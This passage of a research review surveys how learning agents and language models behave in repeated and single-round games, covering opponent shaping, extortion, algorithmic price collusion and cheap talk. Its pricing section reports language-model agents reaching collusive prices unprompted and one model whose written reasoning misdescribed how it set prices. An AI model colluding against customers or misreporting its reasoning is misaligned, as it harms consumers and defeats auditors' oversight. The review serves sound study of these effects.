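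Later methods use meta-learning, in which an agent learns over many games how to influence an opponent that is also learning. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, the shaping agent chooses a policy for a whole game, its opponent learns from the game, and the process repeats. The shaping agent is trained to maximize its total reward, so it can discover how to influence the opponent without a formula for how the opponent learns.

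Whether this leads to cooperation depends on the training partners. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule called DUOS partly against ordinary learners and partly against itself, using the payoffs of the running prisoner's dilemma. In a test of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, DUOS ended up cooperating 16% of the time with an ordinary learner, which cooperated 93% of the time. DUOS cooperated 99.8% of the time with its own copy. M-FOS agents trained only against ordinary learners had almost the worst results of any method in the tournament when they played their own copies, while a version trained partly against other M-FOS learners cooperated almost from the first match.

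DUOS did worse when Lee and colleagues applied the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. It earned more than its partner in every pairing but finished fifth overall, because an agent can out-earn its partner in that game only by hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. The other methods more often hunted stag together. The researchers left two earlier shaping methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, out of the tournament because both failed their reproduction checks, which is a reason for caution about published results in this field.

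Larger groups are also difficult because each agent has less influence on what any one partner learns. A shared reputation can partly make up for this. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that a method based on experience and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA among ten agents.

### Extortion

DUOS's effect on an ordinary learner resembles extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. In a long game, an extortionate strategy guarantees that its user's gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the partner's gain. The partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's payoff by more.

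In the running prisoner's dilemma, the following strategy enforces a multiple of three. Each row starts from what happened in the previous round.

| Extortioner, partner | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last action | Its gain minus three times the partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Defect, cooperate | 7/26 | +7/26 | 7 |
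| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0. In every row, it is 1/26 of the last column. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because the extortioner's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so the extortioner gains three times as much as its partner, whatever the partner does.

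The partner's best response is to cooperate every time. The partner then averages 1.91, better than the 1 from mutual defection, while the extortioner averages 3.73. But if two agents use the extortionate strategy against each other, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero, so they end up with 1 each. Either would do better by cooperating every time, which suggests how two agents that try to extort each other might come to cooperate.

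### Cooperation through in-context inference

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) builds on this idea. Each agent is a small neural network that reads the whole history of a game and chooses its next move. This lets it adapt to its partner within a game, which is called in-context learning. Training slowly changes its weights between games. The agents use no special method for predicting how a partner will learn.

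The payoffs were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Every game lasted 100 rounds. A learner played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner had to work out from its partner's moves which kind it was facing.

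In their main experiment, which used ten random seeds, Weis and colleagues found that learners came to cooperate with each other under both training methods they tried. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent maximises its own reward. In predictive policy improvement (PPI), the agent learns to predict how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead and favours the actions that lead to higher rewards.

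They then studied the proposed mechanism one step at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to identify each strategy during the game and move towards the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using its partner's adaptability to make it cooperate on unfair terms. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 per round and the A2C one about 1.25, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation.
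3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more within a game, and training then reinforced this cooperation across games.

In the full experiment, the fixed strategies keep the learners adaptable, which lets each learner put pressure on the other. Two ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system) support this account. Learners ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told them at the start of each game which strategy or type of partner they faced, and also when they were trained only against another learner. In both cases, they had less need to work out from the moves how to respond.

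The second ablation is harder to interpret for the PPI agents. Before training, these agents normally studied 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, and Weis and colleagues replaced those games with random moves as well. The PPI agents could therefore have defected partly because they were worse prepared, but the A2C agents had no such preparation and also defected.

The result probably depends on which fixed strategies are in the mix. If they all cooperated at rates that did not depend on the partner's moves, defecting would be the best response to all of them, and a learner would have no reason to tell them apart. Weis and colleagues compared an even mix only against having no fixed strategies, so they did not show how small or narrow the mix could be and still produce the result. The networks were also small, and the experiments covered only one two-player game.

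When two A2C extortioners trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. Because the game has a fixed length, a more capable agent might also learn to defect in the last round, which could unravel cooperation in earlier rounds. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for small networks to treat the game as endless. People don't fully follow this backward reasoning either, since Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that their initial cooperation in games of known length depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds.

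No other group appears to have published a replication. The DUOS results indirectly support the finding, because a different method trained on a mix of partners also exploited ordinary learners and cooperated with copies. The theory behind PPI describes another way agents might come to cooperate. In what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, agents may treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

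### When cooperation harms outsiders

Mutual cooperation looks good in a payoff matrix because the matrix shows only the players' payoffs. Suppose two shops each choose between a high and a low price, and their profits match the running prisoner's dilemma. Keeping both prices high raises their combined profit from 2 to 6, but their customers pay more. In algorithmic collusion, pricing algorithms keep prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to do so. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the concept to around 2015 and the heated debate about it to a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues.

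Calvano and colleagues let Q-learners set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The algorithms could see recent prices but couldn't send messages. They learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response looks like a temporary version of grim trigger.

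High prices are harder to sustain when such a response is slow. If a seller in the running game can undercut its rival for $k$ rounds before the rival reacts, grim trigger supports high prices only when $δ^k$ is at least 1/2. The minimum δ is 0.5 if the rival reacts after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.79 after three. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that timing and the visibility of prices also affect how stable collusion is in simulations.

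Researchers disagree about whether punishment keeps the prices high. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that learners can also reach high prices with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish a price cut. Like the Q-learners that gave up on stag, these learners can keep undervaluing a price cut that they tried at a bad moment. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices came much closer to the competitive level when algorithms also calculated what other prices would have earned.

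*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that repeatedly estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best. It also describes a result by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other responds almost optimally to it, prices end up above the competitive level. This couldn't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant and a no-regret learner has to defect, but a market with many possible prices may have no dominant price.

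The disagreement matters for predicting what happens when one seller gets a better algorithm. If punishments sustain the high price, a better algorithm still can't gain by undercutting it. If the price is high because the algorithms failed to learn that undercutting is profitable, a better learner could profit by cutting it. Both seem to happen, depending on the algorithm. Boczoń and colleagues found that pricing algorithms matched people's long-run behavior in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with two players and with more. This suggests that the incentives of the repeated game affect such algorithms, but they could cooperate as often as people do without using the same punishments.

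Q-learners usually need a long period of costly trial and error before they settle on high prices, which is an obstacle to using them in a real market. Language models come already trained, so firms can use them without costly training for a particular market, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out. Sara Fish and colleagues found that language-model agents quickly reached high prices without instructions to collude, and that small changes to the prompt could affect the prices considerably. Their analysis of the models' reasoning identified concern about a price war as one cause, so the high prices are closer to the result of grim trigger than to a failure to learn. Agents can also collude by dividing a market. In *Institutional AI*, simulated firms run by language models with long-term memory did this without communicating directly, each specialising in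 different goods.

Honest reasoning from a language model doesn't rule out collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. They checked separately whether each model's written reasoning reflected its intentions and whether it reflected what drove its prices. The most collusive model's reasoning stated its intention to cooperate but misdescribed how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning described its pricing most accurately still charged more than the one-round equilibrium price in both kinds of market. An auditor therefore has to examine the prices and how they change when a rival undercuts them, as well as the reasoning.

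## What do language models play in single-round games?

In a single-round game, an agent can't punish its partner or learn from it, so a language-model agent's choice depends only on its model and its prompt. Cooperation rates vary greatly between models. In written scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 both cooperated 98% of the time, while two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Rewording the prompt can change a single model's cooperation rate by almost as much.

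### Running and scoring the tests

The prompt usually explains the rules and payoffs and asks for one action. Language models' outputs are partly random, so researchers repeat the same prompt many times in fresh conversations. They often give the actions neutral names, such as J and F, because a word like "cooperate" may sway a model, and they shuffle the order of the actions because models tend to favour the first option. In self-play, two copies of one model play each other without shared memory.

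The simplest score is how often a model picks a given action. To compare different games, researchers also measure how far play is from equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, record how often each agent takes each action, $\hat\mu_A$ and $\hat\mu_B$, and compute the distance to the nearest equilibrium:

$$d = \min_{(\sigma_A^*,\,\sigma_B^*)} \left\| \left(\hat\mu_A - \sigma_A^*,\; \hat\mu_B - \sigma_B^*\right) \right\|.$$

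In the prisoner's dilemma, the distance from equilibrium, $d$, is 0 if both agents always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. In the stag hunt, $d$ is 0 whether both always hunt stag or both always hunt hare, so it doesn't show which equilibrium the agents chose. It can also be 0 when an agent plays badly. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos turned off random sampling, two copies of Llama-3-70B playing matching pennies alternated between heads and tails in step with each other. Their $d$ was 0, but one copy won all 50 rounds.

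Exploitability is the total amount the two agents could gain if each switched to its best response while the other kept its strategy. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If both agents in matching pennies show heads 60% of the time, the row agent could gain 0.16 per round and the column agent 0.24, so exploitability is 0.4.

### Cooperation in high-stakes scenarios

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios. They had GPT-5.1 go through the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, and turn suitable entries into two-player games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing whether a rival state will do the same. The standard prompt describes the outcomes in words, without numbers. Each model played against a copy of itself, and on average the copies missed the outcome with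 the highest total payoff in 39% of scenarios.

| Game | Scenarios | Best outcome reached, average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | Claude Opus 4.5, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 92% | Qwen3 30B, 50% |
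| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | Claude Opus 4.5, 68% | GPT-5 Nano, 23% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | Most models, 100% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 30B, 96% |

In the coordination game, the agents only need to choose the same option. In battle of the sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option.

A miss means different things in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that always follows its dominant strategy scores zero. In the stag hunt, a miss means that at least one copy took the safe action, which is sometimes sensible. The scenarios fix only the order of the payoffs, so they vary in how confident an agent must be in its partner before cooperating is the better choice. In some of them, it may need to be nearly certain.

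The two games sort the models differently:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly like a self-interested agent that trusts its partner. It defects when defecting is dominant and cooperates when the only reason not to is fear that its partner will defect. Claude Opus 4.5 and the two GPT models cooperate less in the stag hunt than when defecting is dominant, even though self-interest gives more reason to cooperate in the stag hunt. A prosocial agent that values both payoffs equally could behave this way, but with the payoffs in the running example, it would hunt hare only if it thought the chance of its partner hunting stag was below 1/6. The models may instead choose the safe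 action because it sounds more responsible in a story about AI risk.

The effect of wording supports the second explanation, at least for some models. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B reached the best outcome 15 to 30 percentage points less often. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. When they presented the prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs without stories, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. These models can evidently identify a dominant strategy, so a model that cooperates in the story version is responding to something other than the payoffs.

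Cobben and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph to the prompt describing a new institution, such as a contract or a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Across six models, the mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, from 62% to 93%, while contracts raised it by only 3 points. Following a mediator can be in each agent's interest in a game with several equilibria, as with the traffic light, but cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma never is. Even if every scenario that still fell short of the best outcome was a prisoner's dilemma, the agents must have cooperated in about 78% of the prisoner's dilemmas. They were probably following the mediator's advice rather than calculating their own payoffs.

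Some of the additions made outcomes worse. In chicken, both sides went straight and crashed in 6% of games without the additions, 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. A model that expected the other side to swerve often went straight, and the other side, a copy of the same model, reasoned the same way.

### Differences between providers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games, using neutral letters for the actions. Its standard prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt have the same payoffs as the running examples. In a riskier stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. These payoffs raise the threshold for hunting stag from 2/3 to 3/4.

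Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The last round is the closest to a single-round game. The table pools ten games about cooperation, four of them prisoner's dilemmas.

| Model | Cooperation, all rounds | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 87% | 0% |
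| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 90% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 63% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated while a partner could retaliate and stopped when it no longer could. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time in the last round, where people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time.

The results are less informative about the stag hunt. Affonso reports that models coordinated 62–85% of the time, but this rate doesn't show how often they hunted stag, because it pools six games and counts two hare hunters as a success. One of the six games is matching pennies, where equilibrium play produces a match only half the time.

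Cooperation fell between generations of OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose in Google's Flash series, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. A company that upgrades its agent to a newer model could therefore find that the agent negotiates very differently.

Affonso concludes that the provider is the best predictor of cooperation, but OpenAI's models alone range from 1.5% to 54%. Some comparisons are also uneven, because nine of the larger models played only against fixed strategies, while the other sixteen also played each other. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of previous rounds, compared with 50% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's partners. Both models mostly copy their partner's last move. If both had faced partners that cooperated half the time, their reported responses imply that Opus would have cooperated about 49% of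 the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of 12 points instead of the reported 32. Differences between partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, because it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

### Words that trigger cooperation

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause of cooperation inside the models. This requires access to the weights, so they used four open models from 2024, which are well behind the current frontier. Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones cooperated in every round of the running prisoner's dilemma, although they were prompted to maximise their own payoff. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, almost always defected.

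The researchers then changed the wording and kept the structure of the game:

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, actions still "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, actions "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models' perfect cooperation depended on the words used for the actions. Llama-3-8B's defection depended on the name of the game, so the model was probably recalling the textbook answer. Llama-3-70B defected almost every time when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that a Qwen model stayed close to equilibrium predictions while a Llama model cooperated much as people do. Prompts may also explain this difference.

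Lekeas and Stamatopoulos traced how the choice forms using the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state after each layer into probabilities for the next word. In Llama-3-8B, the state favours "Defect" through layer 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rises to 95% at layer 30, before the final layer cuts it to 39%. They call the late rise a cooperative override. The same rise appears in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but their final layers reverse less of it, leaving cooperation at 82% and 59%. The rise disappears when the actions are named Circle and Square.

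They also tested whether they could control whether the model cooperated. A model's internal state is a vector, or long list of numbers, and they had found a direction associated with cooperating. At layer 22 of Llama-3-8B, they replaced the state's component along this direction with a fixed value. As they raised the value from −30 to +30, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, compared with 0.39 without the intervention. The model's text remained fluent throughout.

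This is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice in one small model, but weaker evidence for a general "cooperation circuit". When the researchers repeated their procedure on new prompts, they found a nearly unrelated direction that could raise cooperation only to about 0.51. In the stag hunt, pushing the model along the original direction made it choose hare more often. The researchers' own results also contradict their claim that the strength of the final layer's correction matches how the models behave when they reason step by step. Llama-3-70B has the highest final probability of cooperating but defected almost every time after reasoning.

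They also conclude that the override suppresses equilibrium play that the models are otherwise capable of. But on 48 random games with neutral labels, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in only 42%, and Llama-3-70B in none. These older models stopped cooperating when the word "cooperate" was removed, but they showed no general skill at finding equilibria.

### Recall and skill in unfamiliar games

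The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model that answers it correctly may be recalling the answer. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model gave perfect answers on famous games. On unnamed, random zero-sum games, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, counting the best of four attempts. Its performance got worse when it was given worked examples.

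The answer format may have caused part of the difficulty, since the model had to write out both agents' probabilities in a strict layout. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time. Training on solved games with two or three actions helped a great deal, and Qwen3.5-9B then succeeded on 61% of games with five actions.

Changing the labels doesn't always prevent recall. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised the rules of tic-tac-toe and found that models often recognised the game anyway. The disguise barely changed how they played, which suggests that their mistakes came from faulty reasoning about the position rather than faulty recall.

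In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new card games with betting, so that no model could have memorised the solutions. They computed an equilibrium for 27 of their 50 games and had ten models play against it. For 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions, no other action would have earned more on average against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models in the test broke even on average, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

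An agent can have zero regret without playing the equilibrium. An agent that always shows heads in matching pennies has zero regret against a fair coin, but an opponent that noticed the pattern would win every round. The strongest models tended to give the same answer where the equilibrium would randomise. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this, if the models otherwise played the equilibrium. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve, so the models could only be ranked against each other in those games.

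For the strongest models, skill at equilibrium play is therefore no longer the main limit in games of this size. But these games are zero-sum, so each agent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, and it hardly matters which one they play. In the stag hunt the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal, and an agent can't settle it by computing more accurately, because "stag" and "hare" are both equilibrium strategies.

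### Choosing the same equilibrium without talking

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice in true single-round games. Thirteen models played against copies of themselves and were told that the partner was the same model. A score of 0 means the pair earned as much as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 means it reached the highest total payoff. In the running stag hunt example, 0 would correspond to both players hunting hare and 1 to both hunting stag. A pair can therefore "beat Nash" in that game just by playing the better Nash equilibrium.

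GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the stag hunt, and the small open models Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7–0.9. If copies of a model chose independently in the running game, each would have to hunt stag about 87% of the time to score 0.7. In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the open models scored 0.2–0.65 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.47–0.60. These scores are less impressive than they look, because two agents that each cooperate 38% of the time would score 0.5 in the running prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best overall, with a perfect score in five of the seven types of game.

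Knowing that its partner is a copy may itself make a model more likely to cooperate, but Za, Panos and Čuhel report in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate just as much with a stranger whose choices are correlated with their own.

Similarity hurts agents that need to do different things, such as search different rooms. In these games, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, because both copies kept choosing the same action. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two identical agents with identical information can't reliably choose different actions. If there are two actions, the best they can do is choose at random with equal probability, which makes them differ half the time. Sinishaw and colleagues say that nothing in the setup distinguishes the copies, but one plays as Player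 1 and the other as Player 2. If the copies knew their numbers, they could have used them to choose different actions.

When all equilibria pay the same, payoffs give no guidance at all, and agents have to rely on what stands out. Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The aim was to give the same answer as an unknown partner. If $m_j$ of $n$ players choose option $j$, the chance that two randomly chosen players match is

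$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, if seven of ten players choose one option and the other three each choose a different one, two players picked at random match 47% of the time.

The main comparison covered Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2 and 2.5 models with 72 billion, and OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used many kinds of cues, including cultural ones, while the models tended to choose options that were central in some way.

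More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on the list, which doesn't help players coordinate when each sees the options in a different order. Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and they then did as well as people or better. However, all the models received the same instruction, and agents with different owners may not.

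## What do groups of language-model agents settle on when they talk and play repeatedly?

In a single round without messages, copies of a language model often fail to reach the better equilibrium of the stag hunt. Letting the agents talk first might help, since both want to hunt stag together and only need enough confidence that the other will too. Messages that don't commit the players or change their payoffs are called cheap talk. Cheap talk shouldn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is the better choice whatever the partner promises. Game theorists disagree about whether it should help in the stag hunt.

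### Should an agent believe a partner that announces "stag"?

If agent A announces "stag" and B believes it, B's best response is to hunt stag. A then does best by keeping its word, because it gets 4 instead of 3. Joseph Farrell argued in the 1980s that cheap talk can help players settle on one of several equilibria in this way.

Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that B has no reason to believe the announcement, because A benefits from announcing "stag" whichever animal it plans to hunt. Even if A plans to hunt hare, it wants B to hunt stag, since it then gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get if B hunted hare.

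Talk can still help agents coordinate on stag if enough of them are honest against their own interest. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to intend stag or hare, and that a share $h$ of agents intending hare would admit it. After hearing "stag", B should believe that A will hunt stag with probability $1/(2-h)$. This exceeds the threshold of 2/3 only if $h$ is above 1/2.

Aumann's argument also assumes A's intention is fixed before A speaks. If A expects B to believe the message and hunt stag, A should hunt stag too, because that gives A a higher payoff than hunting hare. The lie therefore benefits only an agent that has already settled on hare.

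The incentive to lie also depends on the payoffs. In the simplest version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, so hare hunters gain nothing by misleading their partner. The main experiments with language models have used this version, so they are a fairly easy test for cheap talk.

### One-word messages among four agents

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four agents play a stag hunt. An agent that hunts stag gets 10 if all four do and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunts hare always gets 3. An agent should therefore hunt stag if it is more than 30% sure that the other three all will. If the others choose independently, this requires that each is more than about 67% likely to hunt stag. In one condition, every agent broadcast a single word before choosing.

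When the four agents were different models, none hunted stag without messages, and the reported rate with messages was 48.3%. In groups of two pairs of related models, the rate was 52.2% without messages and 50.0% with them, so messages seem to have made no difference there.

The cooperation rates reported for games with messages are probably half of what they should be. With messages, the paired agents each earned 30 points over three rounds, which is possible only if all four hunted stag every time. Their rate would be 50% if the calculation counted each message as a choice other than stag. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up with an author in common, gives the rate for mixed groups as 96.7%, twice 48.3%. So one word was probably enough to produce almost full cooperation in both kinds of group.

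The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Agents that used "together" or "cooperate" were less successful, perhaps because those words don't name an action. *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* reports that talking helped people cooperate too, even though the students had to work out the payoffs as they played.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a game where agents had a reason to break their word. In each of ten rounds, four agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed. The agents could then pay to punish each other. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, more than the incentives of a single round can explain. With a multiplier of 4, an agent gets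 back a full token for each one it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing, and messages raised contributions from 55% to 100%.

It is doubtful that messages lowered payoffs at the smaller multiplier because cooperative agents became targets, as the paper concludes. With the larger multiplier, four agents that always contributed everything would each earn 800 over ten rounds, but the reported figure is 480, exactly what they would earn in six rounds. If the games with messages were shorter, their totals can't be compared with those from the other games.

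In a separate test, agents first played short dilemmas, and another model wrote lessons from the results into their prompts. Many of these lessons were warnings that cooperation would collapse. The agents then averaged 154 tokens in the ten-round game, compared with 212 for agents without preparation and 251 for agents that played the same short games but received bland advice. So pessimistic expectations from one game can reduce cooperation in another, even when the second game's payoffs haven't changed.

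### Liars and hidden messages

El Mir and colleagues added a liar to the four-player stag hunt. The liar was a simple program that always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. Every game lasted five rounds, and the agents could see what had happened in earlier rounds. The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 85% |
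| One liar | 98% | 43% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 33% |
| One liar that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% |

Hunting stag can never succeed in a group with a permanent hare hunter, so the best response after the first betrayal is to hunt hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually switched for good and averaged 2.42 points per round. Qwen and Llama models usually kept hunting stag and averaged 0.45, although hunting hare would have earned them 3 points every round. In the fifth round of one game, after four failures, a Qwen model still described the others' words as a possible sign of "growing trust". No equilibrium account explains this behaviour, since the agent had all the evidence it needed to do better.

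The liar that hunted hare half the time presents a harder problem. If the other two honest agents keep hunting stag, a stag hunter averages 5, still better than the 3 from hunting hare, so an agent should keep hunting stag if it is more than 60% sure that both of them will. But the honest agents lost confidence, and by round 3 they were hunting stag only half the time, too rarely to make stag worthwhile, which does fit an equilibrium account.

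Some agents distrusted the messages from the start. In one set of games, GPT-4o chose hare in the first round in 8 of 13 cases. In one of these games, it wrote that the players' different capitalisation of "stag" might indicate uncertainty.

El Mir and colleagues also restricted who could see whose messages. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' messages. In a star, the outer agents saw only the central agent's. There were no liars in these tests.

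| All four hunt stag | Everyone sees all messages | Ring | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents told about visibility | 70% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents not told | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that cooperation fails because agents worry about the messages they can't see. That is plausible, since an agent may hesitate if it doesn't know what its partners have heard, but differences in prompt wording must account for part of the gap in cooperation rates. The prompts that told agents about visibility also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", while the other prompts no longer gave the number of players. The rates differ by 30 percentage points even when every agent saw every message.

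### Cooperation over several rounds

Agents can also build trust through their actions. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had copies of Gemini Pro act as two competing firms. Each firm chose how much to produce, and each unit earned it 15 minus the firms' combined output. In the one-round equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both restrict output to 3.75, they each earn about 28, but either could then earn more by producing more.

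In one game, both agents began with an output of 5. The first cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. When the researchers made one agent raise its output to 5.625, the other responded with 5 and returned to 3.75 only after its rival cut output to 2.5. Near the end of the game, one agent began to produce more, and in the final round it played its best response.

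Yao and colleagues contrast this cooperation with Nash equilibrium, by which they mean the equilibrium of a single round. In a repeated game, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint, but these agents knew which round was the last, so reasoning strictly backward from that round would still rule out cooperation.

The prompt also gave the agents a strategy in a second game, where they bid for shares of a resource. It explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and instructed the agents to aim for low bids, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Agents told to consider only the current round reached the one-round equilibrium instead. Agents told only to maximise their total over all rounds changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on where they started. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a plan for conditional cooperation, but it is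 weak evidence that models would find such a plan themselves.

Cooperation also failed in larger groups where agents saw only the total of everyone's actions. An agent could calculate its own payoff from that total, so the incentives alone don't explain the failure. The agents tried to compare themselves with individual rivals and often cited fairness in their written reasoning.

### Races to develop AI

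*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, each company chooses Safe, which advances it by 1 step, or Unsafe, which advances it by 1.5. Unsafe is the dominant action in a single round because its immediate payoff is higher whatever the rival does: 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

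The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company in the lead at the end wins a prize of 100, or half of that if there is a tie. But a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, including its earlier earnings. The chance of a setback is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe. A company that loses the race keeps its earnings, however often it chose Unsafe.

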